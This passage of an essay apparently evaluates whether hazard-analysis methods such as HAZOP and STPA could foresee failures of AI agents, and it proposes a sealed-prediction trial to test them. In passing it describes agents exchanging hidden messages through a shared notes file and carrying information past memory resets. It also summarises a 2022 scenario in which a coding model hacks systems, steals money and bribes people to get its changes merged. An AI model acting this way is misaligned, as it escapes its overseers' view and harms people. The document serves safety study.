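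STPA allows a diagram with many controllers, but 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, far too many to examine one by one. Listing the places that more than one agent can write to and read from would be quicker. The payroll company's notes file is one such place. If the company runs 30 sessions at once with the same file, they can exchange messages through it, which a team would miss if its diagram showed only one session.

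### What was already in print

No published HAZOP or STPA study of either company's test set-up appears to predate the incidents. Several earlier works did describe something close to part of what happened.

| Earlier work | What it anticipated | How the incidents differed |
|---|---|---|
| *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) | A coding system breaks into outside computers to get its work approved | The story concerned a system in use whose aim was human approval |
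| Shah and colleagues (April 2025) | Developers should treat a model as an untrusted insider and restrict its access | The paper set aside harms that arise from the interaction of many agents |
| Mylius (2025) | An agent uses stored files to carry information past a reset of its memory | Many agents passed information to each other |
| Barrett and colleagues (December 2025) | An AI system can behave as its training intended and still cause a hazard | The prompts covered one simple control loop without several AI agents |

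In the 2022 story, the most striking of these, a company trains a model to write changes to software, and the model learns to aim for people clicking "merge", the button that accepts a change. It hacks into other systems, steals money and bribes people to click. The paper describes the story as quite implausible and not expected to happen as written, but with no known technical reason to rule it out. The story came from imagining what a more capable system might do with a slightly wrong aim, which is closer to a premortem than to a HAZOP.

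Mylius's study is the best evidence for STPA here because its systematic analysis identified an unintended channel through storage before the July incident. However, the study concerned a different set-up, and a team would still have had to think of several agents using such a channel at once. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have done internal studies that raised these hazards.

### A fair test

Safety engineers can no longer provide a fair test of whether a HAZOP would have predicted the July attack, because nearly all of them have read about it. Language models offer a partial substitute. Researchers could take a model whose training data ended before July 2026, give it only documents from before the attack and no internet access, and compare its HAZOP with its free brainstorming. They would also have to check that no later training had included information about the attack. The comparison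 would show whether guidewords help that model, but the result might not apply to people.

A test on events that have not happened yet avoids the problem. Building on the earlier suggestion to compare teams over an agent's first year of use, it could run like this:

1. A company about to release an agent provides its design documents, and the organisers remove any mention of known problems.
2. The organisers assign people at random to what-if analysis, HAZOP, STPA or free brainstorming, with the same mix of specialists in each team.
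3. Every team gets the same number of hours, including the time it takes to prepare diagrams and design intents.
4. Each team submits its 30 most important predictions, stating the deviation, its cause and the loss. An outside body seals the lists and records the date.
5. For a year, people who have not seen the lists record the agent's incidents and near misses.
6. Judges match the predictions, rewritten in one style, to incidents without knowing which method produced them.

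The limit of 30 stops a team from winning by writing more. The brainstorming teams matter most, because without them the organisers could not tell whether the guidewords helped or whether any group of experts would have done as well in the same time.

Vague predictions are a difficulty, since "the agent does something unauthorised" would match almost any incident. The organisers can deal with this by mixing invented incidents in with the real ones and calculating:

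score = share of real incidents matched − share of invented incidents matched

A team that matches six of ten real incidents and five of ten invented ones scores 0.1, while a team that matches four real incidents and no invented ones scores 0.4. The judges could also give extra credit for entries specific enough for an engineer to act on.

The number of teams matters more than the number of predictions, because predictions from the same team aren't independent. If HAZOP and brainstorming were equally good and three teams used each, there would still be a one in ten chance that all three teams using one method would outperform all three using the other. With five teams each, the chance would be one in 126. Five teams for each of the four approaches, with five people per team working ten hours each, would take 1,000 hours of staff time, or about half a year's work for one person, which a large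 developer could easily afford.

If a team predicts a serious leak, it would be unethical for the organisers to keep the list sealed for a year and let the leak happen. A safety officer should read every list as soon as the outside body has recorded it, and pass urgent findings to the company. If the company then fixes a hazard, the predicted incident won't happen, and the prediction would seem to have failed. Before fixing the hazard, the company should try to reproduce it in a safe copy of the system, and the judges should count a successful reproduction as an incident.

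The organisers should also write down beforehand how they will interpret the results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| HAZOP or STPA teams score clearly higher than brainstorming teams | The method helps analysts foresee failures of this kind of agent |
| All the teams score about the same, and high | The hazards were easy to foresee, and the company should spend its time on fixing them |
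| All the teams score about the same, and low | The methods add little when the failures are new |
| Brainstorming teams score clearly higher | The structure takes up time that experts could use better |

A company that tests whether a method foresees an agent's failures should report separately on incidents that involve several agents, since the method could do well overall and still miss all of those. Testing one agent for one year would not be enough, because there might be only two or three incidents in that time. Several companies could run the same test on different agents and combine their results.
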